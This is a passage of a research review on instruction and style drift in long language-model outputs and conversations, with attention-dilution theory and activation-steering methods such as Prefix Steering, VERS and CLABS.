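The best evidence on conversations comes from *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), which tests standing conditions. The researchers collected 1,446 constraints that people had given to chatbots, such as "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns". They removed constraints that models usually satisfied without being asked, which deals with the baseline problem that a "polite" token would have. They then built 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each and tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on them. GPT-oss-120B judged every answer separately.

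When a single constraint applied from the first turn to the last, accuracy fell by an average of 26% over the conversation. It fell by 38% when three constraints were given together in the first turn, and by 63% when the conversation started with one constraint and two more were added later. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model, lost up to 12% with one constraint, 25% with three given together and 40% with three added one by one.

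The losses may be larger with three constraints even if adherence to each one fades no faster, because a turn counts as a success only if the answer meets every constraint in force. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found, with 36 constraints and 15 models, that failures were largely independent, so the chance of meeting every constraint is close to the product of the individual chances. If a model follows each constraint 90% of the time in the first turn and 80% in the last, the chance of following all three falls by 22 points, from $0.9^3$ (73%) to $0.8^3$ (51%).

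The 63% figure is even harder to interpret, because it compares a turn with one constraint to a turn with three. If a model followed each constraint 80% of the time, independently and with no drift, its rate of following all of them would still fall from 80% to 51%. Adding rules can lead to violations at any length. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), almost no answers were free of violations by 80 rules in any of the five models tested.

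Even after allowing for this, models did worse once the third constraint had arrived than they did in conversations where all three had been there from the start. The constraints added later were more recent and should have been easier to follow, so distance from the condition can't be the only cause. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new ones.

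By contrast, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level each time a new constraint replaced the old one, even after 40 turns. So the models could still follow a new instruction after many turns. But their accuracy then often fell faster than it had at the start of the conversation.

The judge probably didn't cause the decline, but its errors do affect the scores. On test answers, the judge, GPT-oss-120B, correctly labeled 98.8% of those written to break a constraint and 88.3% of those written to follow one. If the same rates applied in the conversations, a model that never broke a constraint would score about 88% with one constraint and, if the judge's errors were independent, only 69% with three. The real effect may be smaller, since Canaverde and colleagues chose the sets of three partly for agreement among several judges. The judge's $J$ is about 0.87, so with constant error rates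 the measured decline for a single constraint would be about 87% of the true decline.

A more serious complication is that the software removed the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew a model's context, which could delete the opening constraint. Another set of conversations helps test whether this explains the results, because it added and replaced constraints at random and every active constraint came from the previous 15 turns. Average accuracy still fell by 27%, though later turns may also have had more constraints in force. Gemini lost 9% and Qwen3-235B lost 13%, and both stayed above 70% throughout, while most of the other models ended below 60%.

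Tests scored by programs instead of an AI judge have also found a similar decline. Kutomanov's review describes MMMT-IF, a test in which three models answered questions about images over 20 turns while as many as six format requirements accumulated. The share of requirements met fell from 0.81 to 0.64. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised that share by an average of 22.3 percentage points, so much of the difficulty was in finding requirements scattered through the conversation.

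### Long agent sessions

Agent sessions can be far longer than these conversations. The best-documented test of them, *ContextEcho*, examines whether a model keeps the default manner it learned in training, rather than whether it follows a written instruction. For many assistants, that manner includes saying that they have no personal preferences. For example, a Claude model declined to name a favourite programming language after filler text, but after part of a real coding session it chose Python and praised the quick feedback.

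The main comparison tested 23 models from ten organizations in the 1,242-turn session, which contained 9,643 agent steps. It used the five of the benchmark's 25 questions that relate to coding, such as "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers on the 0-to-3 scale, and 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the session than after filler. The gap was 0.83 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B, and 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, though the Kimi figure comes from a single point in the session. Questions with factual answers, such as "What is 7 times 8?", showed essentially no gap, so the models hadn't simply become worse at answering.

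Llama 3.3 70B (−0.03), Claude Opus 4.1 (−0.05) and Command R7B (−0.15) stayed nearly flat or moved slightly the other way. Llama kept the expected manner, scoring about 2.6 after both filler and the session, but Opus 4.1 scored about 0.9 after both, so it had little of that manner to lose.

The drift usually began early. To find out when, the researchers tested four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps, with 25 answers at each point. The table shows the gap at five of those points, and most of these estimates have a margin of error of around 0.4.

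| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.6's manner clearly changed somewhere between steps 5 and 25, then stayed roughly the same. An adherence curve with this pattern drops early and then stays flat for a long stretch, so a straight line fitted to the later points would show no drift.

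A larger study of Claude Sonnet 5 in 57 sessions found the same pattern, with the gap shrinking slightly between the first third of a session and the last. Compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a session with a summary, made almost no difference over 169 occurrences. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the originals, so the cause seems to be the presence of real working material rather than a gradual build-up of one session's history.

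Most of these tests gave the models only a fixed window of the session, which by itself would make a build-up hard to detect. A repeat test with the full history also showed no clear change between the beginning and the end.

The size of the effect is less certain. In the study of 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.17 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, and the combined estimate was only 0.04. The judges agreed much more closely on which models drifted more than others. In the 23-model comparison, every model read a session written by Claude, so models from other companies may have been imitating Claude's style and could drift differently in sessions of their own.

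Tests added in September 2026 include the newest models in any of the studies discussed here. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01. Greater general ability evidently doesn't remove this kind of drift, but GPT-6's result shows that a frontier model can have almost none. These models have not been tested comparably on single long outputs. The VOLTBench and LongWeave results come from much older models, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how current ones would do.

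The change in manner can cause practical problems. When asked for one command with no introduction or formatting, the four Claude models in the original comparison complied less often after a real session than after filler, by 18 to 53 percentage points. Opus 4.1, which had looked stable on the questions, dropped 18 points and wrote answers several times as long. The earlier text was interfering with a new request, so this isn't a case of an old condition fading. Sonnet 4.6 had no trouble when the request specified the exact output, such as a single word or a particular piece of JSON, a common data format.

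### What a short reminder restored

ContextEcho's remedy, called an anchor, is an exchange of about 78 tokens inserted after the session. It contains a reminder that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, followed by one example of a bare command. With the anchor, nearly all the models scored close to 3 on the coding questions.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the reminder practically contains the answers to some of the questions. The reminder also did more than undo the drift, since it gave Opus 4.1 a manner the model hadn't shown even before the filler. After filler, the model scored 0.88 without the reminder and 2.77 with it.

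A comparison on Sonnet 5 separated the effect of the reminder's wording from the effect of interrupting the session at all. The average score was 1.54 with no insertion and 2.91 with the anchor reminder. Exchanges of the same form about unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres, scored between 1.90 and 2.16. An interruption alone therefore helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the wording. Putting the instructions both before the session and immediately before the question worked at least as well as the anchor, scoring 2.99.

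The wording made no clear difference to formatting. On four strict formats that the anchor hadn't demonstrated, Sonnet 5 succeeded 82.1% of the time after a session with no insertion, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the unit conversions. The formatting improvement had also faded considerably 100 messages later.

The effect on the coding questions lasted much longer. The anchor still kept scores near the top of the scale about 100 messages later, and repeating it every 30 messages added little. The effect of restating the session's original goal, however, faded towards the level of no insertion. This is encouraging for porby's idea of periodic reminders, as long as the reminder describes the desired behaviour directly. But the evidence comes from a narrow set of questions, and a reminder to keep a complicated story consistent or a long report formal might wear off much sooner.

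Starting a new session would also remove the drift, but it would discard information that can help the model. Three models chose the details of the next tool call better when the recent session was in their context. The gain came mostly from cases where that session concerned the same task, presumably because it contained the relevant file names and error messages.

### From written instructions to conditioning tokens

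Nearly all of this evidence is about instructions in ordinary words. The exception is ContextEcho's main test, which concerns behaviour trained into the weights. Its results weaken the argument that such behaviour should resist drift because the weights act on every token equally. Even with fixed weights, a model's output still depends on the text in its context.

None of these studies tests a trained conditioning token, such as "formal" or "helpfulness 4", over thousands of tokens. A token might well share the weaknesses of a written instruction, since both are in the input and compete with later text. It could also do worse than an instruction, because a model may be trained only on short sequences. CTRL's were at most 512 tokens long, so they included no examples of a code applying to text several thousand tokens away. But a model trained on long documents with the same label throughout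 could learn that the label still applies at the end.

The closest method in this literature is Hansel, a 2025 method that *On Stable Long-Form Generation* cites as related work. It fine-tunes a model to use hidden special tokens that track the remaining length at intervals in the output. Like the return-to-go in Decision Transformer, these tokens give the model an updated target as it writes. But Hansel controls length rather than style, so its results can't replace a test of a "formal" token.

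## Why would a condition lose its influence?

Drift has two main explanations. One is that the condition gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the text grows. The other is that the model increasingly bases its output on the recent text instead of the condition. Both may be true, but they lead to different expectations for a conditioning token.

### A shrinking share of attention

Attention is the step in which a language model draws information from earlier tokens. Each of the model's many attention heads gives every token so far a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. If token $j$ has the score $s_j$, its weight is

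$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Since attention weights add up to 1, every new token competes with the condition for attention. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a condition of $P$ tokens gets $P/t$ of it at position $t$. A 20-token condition then gets 20% of the attention at position 100 and 0.2% at position 10,000. A single conditioning token gets 1% and 0.01% at those positions.

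Attention heads can weight tokens unevenly, though. For a 20-token condition to keep a 20% share of a head's attention at position 10,000, each of its tokens needs about 125 times the weight of an ordinary token. Because weights grow exponentially with attention scores, a score 4.8 points higher is enough. So training could counteract dilution if the condition kept helping to predict later text in the training data.

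### Two chatbots in conversation

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made an influential early case that fading attention causes drift. The researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, such as "Always reply in French." In each round, the researchers also replaced the latest message to one chatbot with a test question and scored the answer with a short program.

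In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as the conversations went on, and began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5's adherence fell less, by about 10%. The partner's prompt was never in the tested chatbot's input, so the chatbot could only have picked up that behaviour from the partner's messages, which dilution alone can't explain.

Li and colleagues then measured how much attention one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt. The share stayed nearly constant while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, the share would decline smoothly, regardless of who wrote the text. Late in a conversation, one reply adds so little to the total length that this decline would look almost flat. That could explain the nearly constant share during replies, but not the sharp drops between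 turns.

They point out that a model continuing its own text is in the same position as a chatbot within a single turn. If the plateau holds in general, a conditioning token should keep its share of attention throughout a long output, and drift should mainly be a problem in multi-turn conversations. But the evidence for the plateau comes from one attention head in one model, over 12 conversations.

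Their mathematical explanation is also incomplete. In a simplified model, they proved that the tokens a language model generates stay in roughly the same narrow region of its internal space as the prompt, while a user's tokens can widen that region. This doesn't guarantee that the prompt keeps a constant share of attention, because new tokens that resemble the prompt could compete with it more strongly.

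Their remedy, split-softmax, directly increases attention to the system prompt. If the prompt's share of attention is $\pi$, split-softmax replaces it with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and scales down the weights of all other tokens so that the total is still 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Lowering $k$ improved adherence but reduced scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax did at least as well overall as repeating the prompt, though repetition worked better in later rounds.

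Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show only that drift and falling attention occur together. The success of split-softmax doesn't prove that falling attention causes drift, because extra attention might strengthen an instruction even if attention to it hadn't faded. In fact, early in the conversation, when attention had faded least, split-softmax performed best relative to repetition.

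They also compared LLaMA2-7B before and after RLHF. The RLHF version gave the system prompt more attention, but the prompt's share of attention still fell over the conversation. This somewhat supports the idea that RLHF reduces drift, though it concerns attention to a written prompt, not behaviour trained into the weights.

### Holding the text fixed

If two prompts lead a model to write different texts, later differences in its hidden states (the activations it computes at each token) could come from either the prompts or the texts. Xiang (2026) removed this ambiguity in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* by following both prompts with the same human-written text, so any remaining difference must come from the prompts. The title refers to the theorem that a black hole keeps almost no trace of what it formed from.

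The difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt. Beyond the first few layers of trained models, $\alpha$ was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. When $\alpha$ is 0.6, about a quarter of the difference remains after ten times as many tokens. The difference shrank at almost the same rate whether the two prompts were unrelated sentences or sentences that differed by one word, so a more distinctive prompt had a larger effect at first but didn't lose it more slowly. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the texts ran to about 2,000 tokens.

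Xiang also proved a limit on how slowly the difference can fade. The proof assumes that attention scores are bounded and that the activations entering the model's normalisation steps, which rescale them, don't come too close to zero. For a prompt of $P$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers, the difference after $t$ tokens is then at most proportional to

$$\frac{P(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}.$$

The $1/t$ comes from dilution, and the logarithm comes from what Xiang calls relay, in which later tokens absorb information from the prompt and pass it on.

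The theorem puts almost no practical limit on a condition's influence at ordinary lengths. It becomes informative only when $t$ is much larger than $P e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the early layers of a trained 160-million-parameter model, the gap was typically 17 or 18, which makes $e^{\Delta}$ more than 10 million. Even a one-token condition could therefore in principle keep its influence for millions of tokens, so the theorem does not explain the fading measured in these models.

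To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grew with the logarithm of the text's length. If attention were spread evenly, this would exactly cancel dilution. As a placebo, Xiang applied the same boost to an equally long passage at the start of the continuation. The table shows $\alpha$ in the last layer measured and the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

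| Boost | $\alpha$, boost on prompt | $\alpha$, placebo | Perplexity, boost on prompt | Perplexity, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Half strength | 0.48 | 0.63 | +2.6% | +1.3% |
| Full strength | 0.25 | 0.53 | +16.1% | +10.3% |

The prompt's influence faded much more slowly when the boost went to the prompt, so damage to the model can't explain the whole effect. The placebo also slowed the fading a little, probably because the boosted passage had already absorbed information from the prompt. Tuning the boost separately for each head stopped the fading but raised perplexity by at least 140%. These results are good evidence that dilution helps cause the fading in these small models, at least in their hidden states.

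### Why attention weights mislead

Xiang's results also cast doubt on attention weights as a measure of a prompt's influence. Attention to the prompt can overstate its influence because some tokens, called attention sinks, get a lot of attention while carrying little information, and the first token in the text is often one of them. It can also understate the prompt's influence because of relay, where the prompt affects the model through later tokens that have absorbed its information. Both errors could affect Li and colleagues' plot of attention to the prompt.

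The two studies also disagree about whether a model's own text dilutes the prompt much less than someone else's. Li and colleagues' account implies that it should, but in a preliminary run Xiang found that $\alpha$ was about the same whether a person or the model had written the continuation.

Xiang's tests of behaviour support dilution less strongly than the tests of hidden states. When Qwen2.5-0.5B had to answer only in French for 2,048 tokens, a half-strength boost raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94%. But some of the failures may have been in English from the start, which wouldn't be drift. With a larger model, a constant boost did as well as one that grew with the text, though the growing boost should have had an advantage if fading were the main problem. As a side effect of the boosts, the larger model discussed the instruction itself in the second half of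 56–69% of its outputs, up from 19%.

### The influence of recent text

A model can keep writing in a prompt's language after the prompt's direct influence has faded. In another of Xiang's experiments, small models wrote freely from prompts in different languages. After 512 tokens, a word-count classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the latest text more than 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But when the same text followed both prompts, the effect of the prompt's language on the hidden states faded about as fast as the effect of changing a single word. The models writing freely stayed in the prompt's language because they were continuing text they had already written in it.

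A "formal" token might still have a lasting effect on style, even though the classifier couldn't recover the prompt's genre. The classifier was given only 8 or 32 tokens at a time, and the test used three sets of prompts, so it could easily have missed such an effect.

Models can continue their mistakes in the same way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the number of errors in a model's earlier answers and measured its accuracy at a fixed later turn. Models made more new errors when their earlier answers contained more errors, beyond the effect of length. Larger models coped better with length but not with their own errors. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found a similar pattern when new instructions arrived during a conversation. Models stuck to their earlier reasoning about equally strongly whether it was good or bad.

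This imitation can get stronger as the text grows. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents in identical situations copied their previous responses more when they could see a longer history. Dilution and imitation may therefore reinforce each other, because the growing text takes attention from the condition and supplies more examples to copy.

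### Where models settle

Imitation explains why a style persists, but not which style a model drifts towards. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and tracked how those numbers changed. The numbers were similar across models at the start, then moved towards different values for each model. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing sides, and repeated runs ended with similar numbers.

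Their separation score is weaker evidence of distinct regions than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread within one model's responses. They read scores above 1 as separation, and every model scored above 1, but the score can't fall below 1. Two models with identically distributed responses would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2. The differences in behaviour are better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, an AI judge gave Claude Haiku 0.331 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.116 for Qwen 3.5.

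Models assigned a side in a debate answered a questionnaire about their position after each turn. When different models debated each other, GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal gradually became more supportive, while Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout. Grok also leaned towards support when it had no assigned side. It may have held its position because that matched its own tendency, just as a warm persona can seem stable in a model that is warm by default.

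Conversation partners also influenced each other. On average, two different models ended 23.6% closer together than they did when each talked to a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved the least towards its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved the most. So the direction of drift depends on both the model's habits and the other text in its context.

### What the user has just asked

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a model's default character in its activations. They compared the activations of three open models answering as themselves with those of the same models playing roles such as a ghost or a pirate. The average difference is a direction, the Assistant Axis, which measures how close a response is to the usual helpful assistant.

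They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. Simple dilution can't explain such a large difference between conversations with similar numbers of turns.

The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that a response depends mostly on the latest message, not on the model's previous position. That may be too strong. The simulated user was reacting to the model's earlier replies, so those replies could have affected the next response through the latest message. The analysis also didn't include the model's previous position as a separate predictor.

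Changing a model's activations along the axis also changes its behaviour. Preventing them from falling below a normal level cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with little effect on ability. But the axis measures a model's general character, so a model could stay at the assistant end while ignoring a request for formal language.

### Can internal signals give a warning?

If these accounts are right, a model's internal state might reveal drift before the text does. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, combined three signals into a "Fatigue Index":

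- attention to the prompt in the last layer
- the distance between the current hidden state and the one at the end of the prompt
- the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is very sure of the next token and high when it is unsure

On one set of questions, the index identified the most repetitive quarter of outputs with an AUROC of about 0.98. This is the chance that it ranks a repetitive output above a less repetitive one, so guessing would give 0.5. Entropy alone scored 0.95. Falling attention to the prompt scored 0.31, which is worse than guessing, because attention to the prompt tended to be higher in the repetitive outputs. Marwah and colleagues nevertheless gave attention the largest weight in the index because they considered it the most direct sign of instruction following.

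The index was much weaker as an early warning. Its correlation with repetition was at least 0.82 over the whole output, but only about 0.4 when calculated from the first 20 tokens. The outputs were also no longer than 120 tokens, and entropy is already closely tied to repetition. Marwah and colleagues say that the index doesn't cover departures from instructions unless they involve repetition. It could easily miss a model's drift from formal to chatty prose.

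### What to expect of a conditioning token

The accounts make different predictions for a "formal" token at the start of a long output.

| Explanation | What should happen | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The token loses influence with distance | Its effect shrinks even when the intervening text stays the same |
| Imitation of recent text | Formal writing sustains itself until a lapse, which then spreads | Formal text stays formal even after a switch to an "informal" token |
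| The model's habits | The style moves towards the model's default | Outputs from "formal" and "informal" tokens end up alike |
| New messages | There is little drift without outside text | Adherence drops after a user's message, not during the model's own writing |

A token's position could also matter. CTRL puts its control code at the start of the input, where an attention sink often forms. *SinkTrack* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) used that position to preserve information from the prompt. Overwriting the first token's stored information made the model produce nonsense, but letting the first token draw on the prompt improved accuracy on several question-answering tests. This suggests that a conditioning token in first position could keep much of its attention, provided that training makes it carry useful information. The tests didn't measure how long a style would last.

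### An experiment to tell the accounts apart

Xiang's shared-text design suggests a direct test. A model would write long texts, some beginning with a "formal" token and others with an "informal" one. The tester would stop the model at 200, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, swap the opening token in half the texts, and score the formality of the next few hundred words the model writes.

Let $A_{cd}$ be the average formality score with token $c$ and earlier text $d$, where $F$ means formal and $I$ informal. The effects of the token and the earlier text are

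$$\text{token effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{FF}-A_{IF})+(A_{FI}-A_{II})\right],$$

$$\text{text effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{FF}-A_{FI})+(A_{IF}-A_{II})\right].$$

Suppose that at 8,000 tokens the formality score is 0.90 with the formal token and formal earlier text, 0.85 with the informal token and formal earlier text, 0.20 with the formal token and informal earlier text, and 0.10 with the informal token and informal earlier text. The average effect of the token is then only 0.075, while that of the earlier text is 0.725. An ordinary adherence curve for the formal token could still stay at 0.90 and show no drift. The new text would be formal because the earlier text was formal, and one chatty passage might be enough to change it.

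If the token's effect shrinks as the text gets longer, that would be consistent with dilution but wouldn't prove it. The tester could then raise the token's attention score and see whether the effect returns, giving an unrelated token an equal boost as a placebo. To test for imitation, the tester could keep the length fixed and vary how many informal passages the earlier text contains. Replacing some of the model's own text with a user message of the same length would show whether outside text weakens the effect more. If the model's habits are the cause, the original, unswapped texts should grow more alike over time.

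Swapping the token also creates a contradiction that may never have appeared in the model's training data, and the model might ignore the new token for that reason alone. The swap at 200 tokens is a baseline for this effect, since the contradiction is already present but the token is still close.

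## How do interventions during generation hold up over a long text?

A conditioning token gets further from the current word as the model writes, but a developer can repeat an edit to the model's activations at any point in the text. Repeating the edit can damage the writing, so several recent studies have looked for ways to steer less often without losing the effect.

### The same push at every token

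The basic form of activation steering is

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha v,$$

where $h_t$ is the model's activation at token $t$ in one chosen layer, $v$ is a vector that corresponds to the property, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A common way to find $v$ is to average the activations for texts with the property and subtract the average for texts without it.

Activation steering applies the same change at token 10,000 as at token 1, so distance can't weaken it as it may weaken a conditioning token at the start of the text. But the damage from steering can build up, because attention reads from a cache of information about every earlier token. After 1,000 steered tokens, the next token is steered directly and is also influenced by 1,000 altered cache entries. Many of those earlier tokens may have had the intended property without steering, in which case steering them mostly moved the activations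 away from those that occurred in training.

Steering every token can degrade even short outputs. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered the small model Gemma 2 2B away from toxic language while it answered ordinary requests in at most 256 tokens. Steering every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2 and cut the share of distinct word pairs from 0.91 to 0.68, so the answers became less fluent and more repetitive. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) cites an experiment on conversations where edits at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns.

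Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, ran into the same problem with mathematics questions, where constant steering could produce output such as "Since Since Since". Xie's remedy was to reduce the strength as the answer went on:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k.$$

$t$ counts tokens from zero, and $\omega$ and $k$ set how fast the strength falls. When $k = 0$, the strength stays constant. For mathematics, Xie used $k = 3$ or $4$ and a very high starting strength. If $\alpha$ is 600, $\omega$ is 1 and $k$ is 3, the strength is 75 at the second token and below 1 by the ninth. In effect, the intervention edits only the first few words, which is enough to start the model on a step-by-step solution.

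For formatting instructions, Xie kept the steering strength constant. With no written instruction, this steering made 95.6% of answers all lower case, compared with 80.0% for a written instruction without steering. Constant strength makes sense here because every word has to be lower case, whereas a solution only has to start well. But Xie didn't try decaying strength on the formatting tasks, so it might have worked there too.

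### Steering only the opening

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) presents Prefix Steering, a method that edits the last token of the prompt and sometimes the next few, then stops steering. Zhu and Zhu tested it on four open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, keeping to a sentiment, being polite, and giving the final answer to a mathematics problem either inside a box or as plain text.

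Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with less damage to scores on general knowledge or mathematics. In one model, steering more tokens slightly increased refusals of harmful requests but reduced its abilities further. Zhu and Zhu also tried gradually reducing the steering strength and adjusting it automatically. These schedules sometimes gave stronger control, but they didn't consistently beat steering a short prefix on both control and ability.

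In one example, an edit to the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and the rest of the answer continued the refusal. The refusal already written could have sustained the effect in that case. The formatting result is more surprising because the model had to work through the problem before it reached the answer whose format the edit was meant to control, and that reasoning needn't contain any example of the format.

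Their mathematics shows how close such an edit is to a conditioning token. For a single attention head, with the rest of the text held fixed, they proved that under certain conditions an edit to an existing token can give exactly the same output as adding a new token to the prompt. They also worked out how strong one edit must be to stand in for many. If weak edits of strength $\lambda$ apply to a set of tokens $S$, a single edit to token $j$ needs roughly the strength

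$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j},$$

where $a_i$ is the attention that token $i$ receives. If a later token attends equally to 128 steered tokens, one edit has to be 128 times as strong to contribute as much. The required strength grows with the length of the text, so the direct influence of a single edit is open to the same dilution as that of a conditioning token.

This makes it likely that something else helps sustain the behaviour. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the edit may change a lasting internal state, or that it may change the first words, which then influence the rest. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two. They also say that longer outputs, and tasks that need control at several stages, still need testing. Their results are success rates for whole answers, so they can't show whether a polite tone would last for 5,000 tokens.

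### Fifty paragraphs without fading

VERS is the best test so far of whether a repeated edit loses its effect. It applies to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering and often insert checks that begin "Wait" or "Hmm". Vitenko wanted to remove the unnecessary checks.

To build the steering vector, Vitenko trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to turn a description back into an activation. At points where the reasoning model was about to express doubt, the description usually predicted it. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one in which the solution simply continued, and converted both versions back into activations. The average difference between them, scaled to length 1, is the vector $N$. During generation, the program changes the activation only at paragraph breaks:

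$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha\,\lVert h_t\rVert\,N.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the added vector has the same norm as the activation, so the edit is very strong, but it applies to only 3–5% of tokens.

The fading test used Qwen3-1.7B on 120 mathematics questions, with a limit of 6,144 tokens per answer. Vitenko steered at every paragraph break and counted how many paragraphs at different positions in the answer opened with an expression of doubt. As a control, Vitenko applied a random vector of the same length at the same places.

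| Paragraphs | No steering | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The edit worked as well in the last group as in the first, and the text didn't become more repetitive. The last rows come only from the longer answers, which may not be typical, but a serious loss of influence would probably still have shown up.

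The count relies on a list of English words, so it would miss any doubts the model expressed in Chinese. On hard competition problems, the same model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers when steered at this strength. In a separate test on the MATH problems, not shown in the table, steering made no difference to accuracy at the easiest level but lowered it by 8.2 percentage points at the hardest, so some of the checks it removed were probably needed.

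Vitenko then measured how much the edits affected later text through the cache by running 789 steered answers, averaging about 2,450 tokens, through the model twice, once with the edits and once without. At tokens directly after an edited break, the edit typically changed the probability by a factor of almost 800. Everywhere else, 99.1% of the probabilities changed by less than 20%. The effects of the edits therefore barely accumulated or lasted, and VERS kept working in paragraph 50 because that paragraph received its own edit.

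### How a short edit and a repeated one can both work

These results are compatible because a refusal depends mostly on its first few words, whereas the model can express doubt at every paragraph break. After "Sorry, I cannot help", the most likely continuation is more refusal. From the sixth paragraph on, the unsteered model expressed doubt at about 40% of the breaks. An edit at the start of the text might not affect what the model does at the fortieth break, but VERS makes an edit immediately before each one.

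The position of the edits also explains why the reports of damage disagree. Editing at every token alters the whole cache, while VERS edits at most 5% of tokens. The strength of the edits still matters. At $\alpha = 2$, the largest model Vitenko tested, Qwen3-235B, hit the token limit in 39% of its answers to competition problems.

A repeated edit can also work after a long stretch of unsteered text. In another of Vitenko's tests, steering began only once the model's answer had settled, typically after about 540 tokens of normal reasoning. Steering shortened the remaining reasoning by 75% with no clear change in accuracy, so the doubts already in the text evidently didn't prevent it from working.

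For a property such as formality, this suggests that an early edit may be enough for as long as the text stays formal, because formal sentences make more formal sentences likely. After a lapse, the model would need another edit. A rule that the text doesn't reinforce, such as "never mention prices", would probably need repeated edits from the start. None of these studies tested this, which would require applying both schedules to the same behaviour over the same long outputs.

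### Steering only when the signal drops

A fixed schedule pushes the model whether or not the text needs it. Eshraghi and colleagues' alternative, CLABS (closed-loop adaptive Bernoulli steering), measures the model's activations as it writes and steers more often when they fall short of a target. At each token, it goes through four steps:

1. It measures how far the activation $h_t$ points in the desired direction $u$, and expresses this in standard deviations from the usual value: $\hat s_t = (h_t \cdot u - \mu)/\sigma$. This is the alignment signal.
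2. It subtracts the signal from a target $s^*$ to get the error, $e_t = s^* - \hat s_t$.
3. It updates a running average of the error, $\bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta e_t$. With the setting used, $\beta = 0.2$, this covers roughly the last five tokens.
4. It computes a probability of steering, $p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t$, cut off at 0 and 1. A random draw with that probability decides whether to add the vector.

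The constants $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$, set to 1.0 and 0.2, control how strongly the probability responds to the current error and to the running average. Eshraghi and colleagues tuned $p_0$ so that the program steered a chosen share of tokens, called the budget. This let them compare ways of choosing tokens with about the same number of edits.

At these settings, the running average makes the program respond only slightly more to a lasting error than to a brief one. If the error rises from zero to 0.3, the probability goes up by 0.312 at the first token, and the increase approaches 0.36 if the error stays there.

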